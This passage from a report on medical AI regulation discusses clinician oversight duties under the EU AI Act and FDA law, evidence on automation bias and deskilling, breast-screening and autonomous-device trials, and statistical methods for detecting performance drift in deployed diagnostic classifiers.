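Article 26(2) requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A junior radiographer who notices a run of odd results but is not allowed to suspend the software lacks authority. A consultant with 20 seconds for each scan has authority and competence, but arguably not enough support. The article does not set a reading time or number of readers, and it leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff.

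The Commission's planned delegated acts could narrow, for devices, the manufacturer's duty under Article 14 of the AI Act to make oversight possible, but not the hospital's duty under Article 26 to carry it out. Hospitals might then have to oversee a product whose manufacturer had a duty to make oversight possible only under device law, which currently contains much less on the subject. Section 5 of Annex I to both the MDR and the IVDR already applies, and requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors and to consider users' knowledge, training and working environment. A notified body could reasonably ask for evidence on over-reliance under that section, but neither regulation mentions it.

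### How oversight enters US law

In the US, the manufacturer describes the clinician's role in the intended use, and the FDA reviews evidence for that role. Software sold as a second check needs evidence from readers who give their own opinion before seeing the software's result. If the manufacturer later wants to sell the software for clinicians to use during their first reading, it will probably need new evidence and possibly a new clearance.

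User testing can show whether people understand the output. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each user group. With 15, a problem that affects one user in ten will appear at least once in 79% of tests, which is adequate for finding a confusing button. Over-reliance on the software is harder to find this way because it shows only when the software is wrong, and a short usability test may include no such case. A reader study with enough software errors can measure over-reliance, and the special controls for some device types require reader studies.

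The label can carry an instruction to read the whole image and not only the marked areas, but the FDA has little power over whether the radiologist follows it. Under section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the statute does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a lawfully marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. The FDA therefore has no counterpart to Article 26 of the EU AI Act. State medical boards, malpractice courts and hospitals supervise most of what clinicians do with the software.

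### Why image classifiers fall outside the decision-support exemption

Congress did make a clinician's ability to check the software part of the legal test for one group of products. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the same act, which has been in force since 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
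2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

An image classifier fails the first condition, no matter how clear its explanations are. A program that applied a published guideline to a radiologist's written measurements of a lung nodule could qualify, but not one that measured the nodule on the scan, even if the radiologist could check the measurement in seconds.

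That distinction is crude, since some image findings are easier to verify than a risk score built from 40 items in a patient's record. But a neural network's weights do not provide reasons that a doctor can assess. The doctor can look at the image again, but that gives a second opinion rather than a review of how the software reached its answer.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options failed the third condition. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change this policy because guidance is not binding. The revision does not help image classifiers, because they fail the first condition, which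 is set by statute.

### Experiments on over-reliance

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how wrong suggestions affect radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI, and the suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 50.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
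|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced groups did better, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, so these figures cannot serve directly as the catch rate in the calculation above.

An experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), comes closer. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with made-up AI results. For the X-rays that the supposed AI wrongly cleared, the radiologists' miss rate was 2.7% without AI, 33.0% with it, and 20.7% when the display also outlined suspicious areas. Even at the highest rate, they caught about two-thirds of the false negatives,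 far more than the deferential clinician in the example. However, only four X-rays were wrongly cleared, and the radiologists rarely missed any of these unaided, whereas the cases that a real AI misses are likely to be harder.

The improvement with outlines suggests that display design can reduce over-reliance. Training alone may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors were given six written cases and advice from a chatbot. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The half whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the group that received unaltered advice. Chatbot advice on written cases differs from a classifier's flag on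 a scan, but the result suggests that a manufacturer could make users fully "aware" of automation bias, in the language of Article 14, and change their decisions very little.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who work with AI for months may also become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced software that highlights possible polyps. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

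This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused part of the fall. The centres' total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 in the second period, including 734 with AI, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. The finding justifies a longer study with a comparison group, but it does not establish that AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

If regular use of diagnostic software erodes radiologists' own skill at reading images, it weakens oversight in a way that a reader study before sale cannot measure, because the readers in such a study trained without the software. A radiologist who has used it daily for five years may catch fewer of its misses and would be less prepared to work when the system is down.

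### Large trials of AI-supported breast screening

Results from breast screening are much more encouraging than the laboratory experiments. The largest randomised trial, MASAI, enrolled about 106,000 women in Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group. In the AI group, one radiologist read every mammogram, and a second read only those that the software scored 10 on a scale of 1 to 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for higher-risk examinations, marks on suspicious areas.

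Hernström and colleagues published the detection results in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer results in 2026. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
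| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, 53 of them invasive. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial ruled out an increase of that size but did not show a reduction. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women. The trial used one AI product in one country, with mostly experienced readers.

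The German PRAIM study (Eisemann et al., 2025) shows more directly how radiologists and AI caught each other's errors. It followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, where 119 radiologists could choose whether to use AI. They detected 6.7 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI. Because the radiologists chose when to use AI, the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment did not remove.

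The software in PRAIM labelled more than half of the examinations as normal. It also raised an alert if a radiologist read an examination as normal but the software scored it as very suspicious. In the AI group, alerts on 3,959 examinations led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also requested further review of some examinations the software had labelled normal, and doctors found 20 cancers among them. The AI group had about 261,000 women, so radiologists read at least 6,500 examinations labelled normal for each of those cancers.

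If the hospitals had let the software clear those women without a radiologist, they would have missed 20 cancers that the radiologists found, but avoided more than half of the reading. This count excludes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. It is also unclear how many more cancers the radiologists would have found if they had not seen the software's "normal" label.

### Autonomous retinal screening

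IDx-DR analyses retinal photographs without a clinician reading them. It recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year. The staff who take the photographs are not trained to read them, so they cannot catch the cases the software misses, which were about 13% of cases in its main trial.

The product could still satisfy Article 14. Staff can learn which patients the software is suitable for, retake a bad photograph, refer a patient with blurred vision whatever the result, and stop using the device if it starts rejecting most images. A notified body may well find this proportionate, given the low urgency of the disease. Under Article 26, the clinic would also have to choose someone competent to oversee the system, perhaps an ophthalmologist who regularly checks a sample.

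Reviewing such a sample can expose a serious fault, but a small sample will identify few of the patients whose disease the software missed. Suppose a clinic screens 2,000 people a year, of whom 200 have the disease. With the trial's accuracy, the software would clear about 1,660 people, including 26 with the disease. A random sample of 100 cleared patients would contain one or two of these. If a fault raised the number of missed cases from 26 to 100, the sample would contain about six, which an attentive reviewer should notice.

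In the US, the FDA reviewed the software as a test that works without a reader, so the evidence that it could do so was part of the authorisation. The special controls cover user training, but US law does not require the clinic to appoint anyone to check results afterwards.

### Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist when its confidence is high, and leaves the rest for people to read. Oxipit obtained a class IIb certificate for it under the MDR in 2022. Plesner and colleagues tested this approach in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023) on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Radiologists who set the reference standard judged 1,100 of them abnormal.

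The software correctly reported 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal. It also reported 10 abnormal X-rays as normal, including one with a critical finding. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports, written in routine work. On these figures the software was much safer than the readers it would replace, but it would have removed less than a tenth of the workload. Of the 130 X-rays it reported as normal, 10 (7.7%) were abnormal. That share reflects a hospital population in which most patients had an abnormal X-ray, and it should be far lower among healthy people having a routine check.

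Radiologists at a hospital using this system could not correct the 10 errors, because they would never see those images. Article 14 would allow this if the manufacturer and hospital had other ways to notice malfunctions and intervene. The EU's radiation protection directive, 2013/59/Euratom, may be a bigger obstacle. It already requires member states to ensure that every medical X-ray takes place under a practitioner's clinical responsibility, which includes evaluating the result. National law determines whether a practitioner can meet that duty by approving an autonomous system and auditing it. Retinal photographs involve no X-rays, so the directive does not affect IDx-DR.

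The US radiology device types described earlier assume that a clinician also reads the images, so a manufacturer could not easily use them for a classifier that works without one. Removing the clinician would probably create a new intended use, and the manufacturer would then need a De Novo request or premarket approval.

### Whether the law should require a human reader

Medical associations have generally wanted to keep a doctor in charge. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI* (2020) reported that two US radiology societies had told the FDA that autonomous radiology tools were not yet safe and had not been tested enough. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reported that the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy at its annual meeting in June that AI should be an assistive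 tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Doctors have a financial interest in this position, but there are good arguments for it.

A reader makes different mistakes from the software and so can catch some of its errors. Readers can also notice findings outside the classifier's task, such as a broken rib when the software detects only pneumonia. They may also recognise a fault that no premarket test covered, for example a new scanner setting that makes every image too dark.

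One argument against a general requirement for human review is that, where no specialist is available, a patient may have to choose between an autonomous test and none. Human review also takes time that might help more patients elsewhere, as the 6,500 examinations per cancer in PRAIM suggest. Adding a person also does not always improve accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to outperform both where people alone were better than the AI.

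Human review in name only may be worse than either real review or none. If a hospital expects a radiologist to approve 300 AI reports an hour, the patient gets little protection, and the radiologist may be blamed for missed findings.

On this evidence, requiring a person to read every case would be too blunt. It would stop retinal screening in clinics that have no other way to provide it, and it would count a hurried approval as oversight. A better rule would require manufacturers that rely on a clinician as a safeguard to measure how many of the software's misses clinicians catch and how many of its correct flags they dismiss. Manufacturers that remove the clinician should have to show that the software alone is at least as safe as current practice. US reader studies come close to measuring these catches and dismissals for some radiology software, although they may report only the net improvement.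 Article 14 could lead to similar evidence in Europe if technical standards or notified bodies require it, but the article itself requires only that effective oversight be possible.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices

The same question is harder for generative AI, which produces new text or images and can answer questions its manufacturer never anticipated. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, discusses how the agency should assess such products. It is not binding, and the FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and does not settle whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. Most diagnostic classifiers are not generative, but the paper sets out the agency's most explicit thinking on how risk increases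 with less human control.

It places each function on two axes. One is how independently the device acts, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four steps:

1. The device gives information without directing anyone to act.
2. It directs the user towards a particular action.
3. It takes the action itself under a health professional's supervision.
4. It acts fully autonomously.

The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. In an FDA example reported by MedTech Dive, a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event belongs to the first step. Prescribing antibiotics for strep throat and starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke could both be fully autonomous, but an error in the stroke treatment would be much more dangerous. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*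 (2026) adds that advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high even though it is only information. In the FDA's view, the wording "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive. Functions for patients may also count as riskier because patients are less able to check the output.

Lenz compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ordinary risk management, because as autonomy rises, oversight falls and errors become more likely to cause harm. The comparison is imperfect because the activity axis describes what the device does with its output, which differs from how many errors a person would catch. IDx-DR diagnoses without a human reader but only recommends a referral, so it would probably sit at the second step if the grid applied to it. A supervised device could sit at the third step even though its supervisor approves everything.

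The FDA is also considering an evaluation loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A manufacturer would first test the finished product on standard benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical settings, using evidence that could range from past patient data to a prospective trial. Riskier functions would need more evidence. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with such submissions, says the benchmarks would include tests of automation bias and of human checkpoints before irreversible actions.

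RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It warns that sharp boundaries would tempt manufacturers to design for the categories instead of the risks. It also wants the grid to take account of any human reviewer between the output and the clinical decision, including the reviewer's qualifications. This is reasonable in principle, but the experiments on over-reliance suggest that the FDA should take a reviewer into account only where the manufacturer has measured which errors the reviewer catches.

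*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups want technology companies to answer for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The AMA called for oversight based on risk. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. US states license doctors, so a federal test of a machine's clinical competence would come close to the states' role in licensing.

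Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the FDA has not said which generative functions are devices, how the grid relates to classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Covington expected formal policy to take months or years, noting that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later. The FDA has since listed a first draft among its priorities for fiscal year 2027. Until it adopts a firmer policy, manufacturers of generative devices have to use the existing routes to market, and the grid has no legal effect on a device's class or the evidence it needs.

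## What drift is and how it can be detected

Drift is a change after launch in patients, inputs, disease frequency or clinical practice that can alter a classifier's performance even when the software stays the same. A hospital that installed a mammography classifier three years ago may since have replaced its scanners, begun inviting younger women for screening and adopted new diagnostic criteria, so the accuracy figures in the manual may no longer hold there. The most direct way to detect drift is to compare the classifier's results with true diagnoses, but hospitals often learn these late, and for some patients they never learn them.

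### Three kinds of change

In the usual notation, X is the input, such as an X-ray, and Y is the true diagnosis (1 for disease, 0 for no disease). P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) is how common the disease is, and P(Y | X) is how likely the disease is given a particular input.

In an input shift, or covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) names a new scanner as a common cause. Google's mammography classifier, for example, flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine, against 6.3% on an older model from the same maker (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). An update to a scanner's software can also matter. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect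 the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which new image-processing software made an AI flag about four times as many cases, although the change was hardly visible. The audit itself covered 498 UK mammography systems and found up to seven versions of the workstation software in use on a single scanner model.

In a prevalence shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Patients with the disease look the same as before but make up a larger or smaller share of all patients. For example, a lung screening programme for heavy smokers may start inviting light smokers, among whom cancer is rarer. The classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but its positive predictive value falls. *ESR Essentials*, practice advice from European imaging specialists, describes an authorised lung-clot classifier for which false alarms would rise from 63% of flags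 at a prevalence of 3% to 84% at 1%.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), meaning that the same input now has a different correct answer. In 2016, for example, an international panel of pathologists stopped classifying one slow-growing type of thyroid tumour as cancer. The tissue's appearance had not changed, but a classifier trained on the older labels would still classify it as cancer.

Real changes often combine more than one kind of drift. The light smokers in the wider lung programme may also have healthier lungs, so the images change as well as the prevalence.

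### Software faults and poor performance since launch

A software fault can look like drift. The Mayo Clinic runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms, and *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes two whose weekly runs dropped to zero. In one case, a series of scans had a new name that the routing software didn't recognise. In the other, changes to the computer systems had cut the connection. Both faults were in how images reached the algorithms, so retraining the algorithms would not have fixed them.

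A hospital can identify many such faults by running a fixed set of stored images through the system again. If the scores differ from those recorded at installation, something in the software has changed. If they are identical, the cause is more likely to be the new patients or images.

If a classifier has performed poorly at a hospital since its launch there, the cause is a mismatch between the hospital and the manufacturer's data. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) calls this "setting drift", as opposed to "temporal drift". The same problem can count as either, depending on the baseline. Kelly and colleagues ran the Google classifier at 12 London screening sites in late 2023 and early 2024, without letting its results affect care. They had set its threshold on images about eight years old. It flagged 11.3% of women at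 one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. For the manufacturer, this was temporal drift, because scanners, patients and readers had changed since the older images were taken. For the London sites, the flag rate had been too high from the start, so a monitoring system that used the first weeks as its baseline would not have detected the problem.

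### What hospitals can monitor without the diagnosis

Hospitals can track four signals soon after each scan.

| Signal | How to monitor it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Image properties | Convert images to lists of numbers with a neural network and compare recent ones with a reference set | Raises alarms about changes that do not affect accuracy |
| Scores | Compare the distribution of recent scores with the reference distribution | Often misses a change of scanner |
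| Flag rate | Count the share of patients flagged each week | Hardly moves when the classifier misses more cases of a rare disease |
| Clinician disagreement | Count how often clinicians reject the result | Falls if clinicians stop checking |

One way to compare scores is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two groups in the share of patients scoring at or below any given value. Suppose 70% of the reference patients scored 0.3 or less, but only 58% of recent patients did, and this gap of 12 percentage points is the largest. With 500 patients in each group, a gap above about 9 points is significant at the 5% level, so this result would raise an alarm.

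The flag rate is the simplest signal of drift, and in London it revealed the problem without follow-up diagnoses. After about two weeks, Kelly and colleagues saw that the rate was too high and raised the threshold, which brought it down to 6.7% and 10.0%. The classifier's area under the curve was still 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen breast with cancer had a 98% chance of scoring higher than one without. Anyone who monitored only that measure would have missed the problem, because it does not depend on the threshold.

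The flag rate is much less useful for detecting missed cases of a rare disease. Among 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 585 people, 90 of them correctly. If sensitivity falls to 80%, it flags 575, but chance alone often changes the total by 20 or more.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) monitored images, outputs and clinician agreement for two commercial chest X-ray products, using stored images from two NHS trusts. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. At one trust, the platform marked 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and 90% of these had quality problems, such as poor positioning. But the method sets its threshold so that nearly a tenth of ordinary images exceed it, which means the number marked is not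 itself a sign of drift. The outputs triggered alarms for four findings, though some of the alarms may have been due to chance. At the other trust, four trainee radiologists agreed with the AI more often as the sessions went on. Without true diagnoses, the researchers could not tell whether the trainees had learned to trust a good product or had become less careful.

### Detection rates in simulated monitoring

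The FAMOS study did not introduce any known drift, so it could not measure how often the platform would detect drift. Other researchers have introduced changes on purpose, mostly in experiments from about two years ago.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, varied the mix of scanners, patients and disease in sets of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. With 250 mammography examinations, tests on the classifier's scores detected 25% of scanner changes, while tests on image properties detected at least 80% with any trained network. Tests on the scores were much better than tests on image properties at detecting changes in prevalence. With 1,000 samples, combining the two kinds of test detected more than 80% of nearly every type of change, and the false-alarm rate stayed near 5% in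 most datasets.

The combination can also show which kind of shift has occurred. The method estimates the new prevalence from the scores, resamples the reference set to match, and compares the images again. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed; otherwise, prevalence explains the shift. With 500 images, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts, and with samples of similar size it identified 89% of scanner changes. The cause matters because adjusting the scores for a new prevalence can make results worse if the real cause is a new scanner.

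In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) simulated monitoring after sale with 130,486 retinal images. Their best method was to train a second classifier to tell reference images from recent ones. If this classifier does better than guessing, the two groups differ. The method detected every shift towards a particular level of image quality with a sample of 1,000 images, but needed more than 30,000 to detect a shift in patients' sex.

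How easily the method detected a change was a poor guide to how much harm the change could do. The diagnostic model's sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 66% or 67% at every level of image quality, so a shift in image quality that the method detected every time would hardly have affected it. Sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% between ethnic groups, so a shift in the ethnic mix of patients could have mattered a great deal.

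### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

During the first wave of COVID-19, the chest X-rays given to one classifier changed without a measured drop in its average performance. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. Tests on the images and the classifier's scores detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, but the area under the curve, averaged over 14 findings, stayed stable. An average can hide a decline in one finding, but on this evidence a hospital that withdrew the software at the first alarm would have lost a working tool.

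The thyroid tumours illustrate the opposite problem. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 tissue slides, of which 100 show cancer and 900 are benign. It flags 95 of the cancers, including all 15 tumours of the type that pathologists later reclassified as non-cancerous, and 18 of the benign slides. After the reclassification, only 80 of its 113 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value falls from 84% to 71%. The slides, scores and flag rate are the same as before, so no test on them could reveal the fall.

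*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. If any kind of change is possible, two situations can produce identical inputs but different true diagnoses, and collecting more inputs without diagnoses cannot tell them apart.

Methods that estimate accuracy without diagnoses must therefore assume that some things stay fixed. *CheXstray* (2022), an early monitoring system for chest X-rays, assumes that P(Y | X) does not change, as does importance weighting, one of the methods in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). Suppose a classifier was right on 95% of X-rays from fixed machines and 85% from portable ones, and the share of portable X-rays rises from 20% to 60%. Weighting the old results by the new shares lowers the estimated accuracy from 93% to 89%. The estimate is wrong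 if accuracy on either type of X-ray has also changed.

Some label-free methods only rank models. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports an experiment that ranked six chest X-ray models at new hospitals. In the best case, the ranking matched the true order except that two adjacent models were swapped. Such a ranking could help a hospital choose between products, but it would not show whether the best one was good enough.

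Monitoring can also fail when the inputs do change. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation in which a mental-health classifier's positive predictive value fell from 78% to below 70%, and none of the monitors that worked without diagnoses gave a reliable signal.

### How many confirmed cases are needed

To detect a fall in sensitivity directly, a hospital needs patients with confirmed disease. The approximate number is:

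n = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the original sensitivity and p₁ the lower one that the hospital wants to detect. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, z₁ is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall, z₂ is 0.84. For a fall from 90% to 80%:

n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 69

With 69 cases, about seven misses would be normal, and the hospital would raise an alarm if the classifier missed 12 or more. Because the formula is approximate, the exact chance of detecting the fall is nearer 75%.

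At a prevalence of 1%, finding 69 cases requires establishing the diagnosis in about 6,900 randomly chosen patients. A clinic that screens 2,000 people a year would need almost three and a half years to do this, while a national programme that screens 500,000 a year would need about five days. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, takes about 250 cases, or 25,000 patients. The hospital needs the full number of cases from each subgroup that it monitors separately.

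Specificity is much easier to monitor because most patients are healthy. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% with the same error rates takes only about 150 healthy patients. A monitoring plan that looks thorough can therefore detect a rise in false alarms quickly but barely detect a rise in missed disease.

### Late and selective diagnoses

These calculations assume that the hospital knows the diagnosis when it runs the test. In breast screening, some cancers are diagnosed only years later. Kelly and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at screening, but 54.1% when they added those diagnosed over 39 months of follow-up. Some of the later cancers were probably invisible or absent on the original mammogram, so the lower figure counts as misses some cancers that the classifier could not have found. A programme that waited for full follow-up would also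 learn of a decline more than three years late.

Shorter delays in receiving diagnoses can also hinder detection. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* models a service that sees 300 patients a day and has an alarm for a clear fall in positive predictive value. The alarm went off a week late when diagnoses were delayed by a week, and it never went off when they were delayed by a month, though the simulation covered only about 34 days.

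Many hospitals confirm the diagnosis only in patients the classifier flags. If they never discover the cases it misses, its sensitivity appears to be 100%, no matter how many there are. They can still measure the positive predictive value, but for a rare disease this changes little when sensitivity falls. In the example with 10,000 patients, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% lowers the positive predictive value only from 15.4% (90 of 585) to 13.9% (80 of 575).

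A clinic can look for missed cases by checking a random sample of cleared patients, as it might in retinal screening. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests the same for X-rays that software reports as normal. This is slow for a rare disease, because the 9,415 cleared patients in the example include only 10 missed cases at the original sensitivity. A hospital can save effort by checking a larger share of the cleared patients who have fairly high scores, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven selection.

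Statisticians are developing methods that need fewer confirmed diagnoses. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers how to choose the patients whose diagnoses would be most informative. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) estimates sensitivity by combining data from a small group of patients with known diagnoses and a large group without. This second method was tested on simulated data and wine ratings, so it is still uncertain how many fewer diagnoses a hospital would need to confirm.

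### Repeated tests and control charts

A 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for a single test, but monitoring requires repeated tests. If a hospital runs an independent test every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the yearly risk to about 5%. But each test then needs about 160 confirmed cases instead of 69 to detect the same fall. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on income data, the correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made detection worse.

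Control charts are designed for repeated measurements. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations, so a modest but lasting decline eventually triggers an alarm. To detect a fall, the hospital updates a running total S each day:

new S = max(0, old S + normal value − allowance − today's value)

It raises an alarm when the running total, S, exceeds a limit. Suppose the normal value is 0.86, the allowance is 0.03 and the limit is 0.20. A day at 0.80 adds 0.03 to S, and a normal day subtracts 0.03, though S never drops below zero. Starting from zero, seven days in a row at 0.80 raise S to 0.21 and trigger the alarm.

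A 2024 study led by FDA scientists, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues), simulated a fall in a performance measure from 0.86 to 0.83, with a daily standard deviation of 0.05.

| Allowance | Limit | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 27 days | 404 days |
| 0.03 | 0.25 | 37 days | 1,251 days |
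| 0.05 | 0.20 | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 424 days | 62,519 days |

A hospital that accepted roughly one false alarm every three years would detect this fall in about five weeks. If it wanted almost no false alarms, detection could take more than a year.

Prathapan and colleagues also tested the chart on mammograms from 12,800 women without cancer, at 100 examinations a day. They applied a noise filter to the later images, which raised the classifier's specificity from 83.7% to 87.6%. With one choice of settings, the chart detected the change in about four days on average, with 990 days between false alarms. They monitored specificity because the dataset had too few cancers. A filter that makes the classifier flag fewer healthy women might also make it miss more cancers, which this chart could not detect.

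Drift-detection settings that work for one group of patients may not work for another. *KAISEN* (2026) describes a CUSUM chart that detected 40 of 48 simulated shifts in clinical risk models, after about 3,000 patients on average, with 27 false alarms. All the false alarms occurred in one of three cohorts, and seven of the eight missed shifts were in another.

### What a monitoring rule can reasonably demand

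Monitoring run counts, flag rates, scores and scanner software versions is fairly cheap and needs no diagnoses, so a rule could reasonably require it for every classifier. The baseline should include the manufacturer's validation data as well as the hospital's first weeks; otherwise, a problem like the one in London could be mistaken for normal behavior. Hospitals need to keep the records long enough to investigate problems. Luis and colleagues lost the image and output data from one of their two trusts because the platform kept them for only 30 days.

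An alarm from these signals is a reason to check confirmed diagnoses, but is not enough on its own to justify withdrawing a product. Some checks should also take place without an alarm, particularly after diagnostic criteria change, because concept drift may never trigger one.

The duty to prove that sensitivity for a rare disease is stable suits a manufacturer or a national screening programme, because either can pool confirmed diagnoses from many hospitals, including those for a sample of patients the classifier cleared. A drop in sensitivity at one hospital barely changes the pooled figure, so each hospital still needs to monitor its own flag rate and input data.

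In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked which monitoring methods already work in practice and what should trigger a closer evaluation, but it proposed no policy. Regulators have little reason to prescribe one statistical method, because the best choice depends on the disease and the type of change. They could instead require manufacturers to state in advance the smallest fall in sensitivity they intend to detect, how long detection should take and how often they expect false alarms. *AIM-CU*, a tool from FDA researchers, helps by choosing CUSUM chart settings that keep false alarms to an acceptable rate and estimating how long detection will take. Under such a rule, a manufacturer that planned to confirm 500 randomly chosen diagnoses a year for a disease with 1% prevalence would have to disclose that it expected only five cases, far too few to detect a fall in sensitivity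 from 90% to 80%.

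## Planned monitoring after sale

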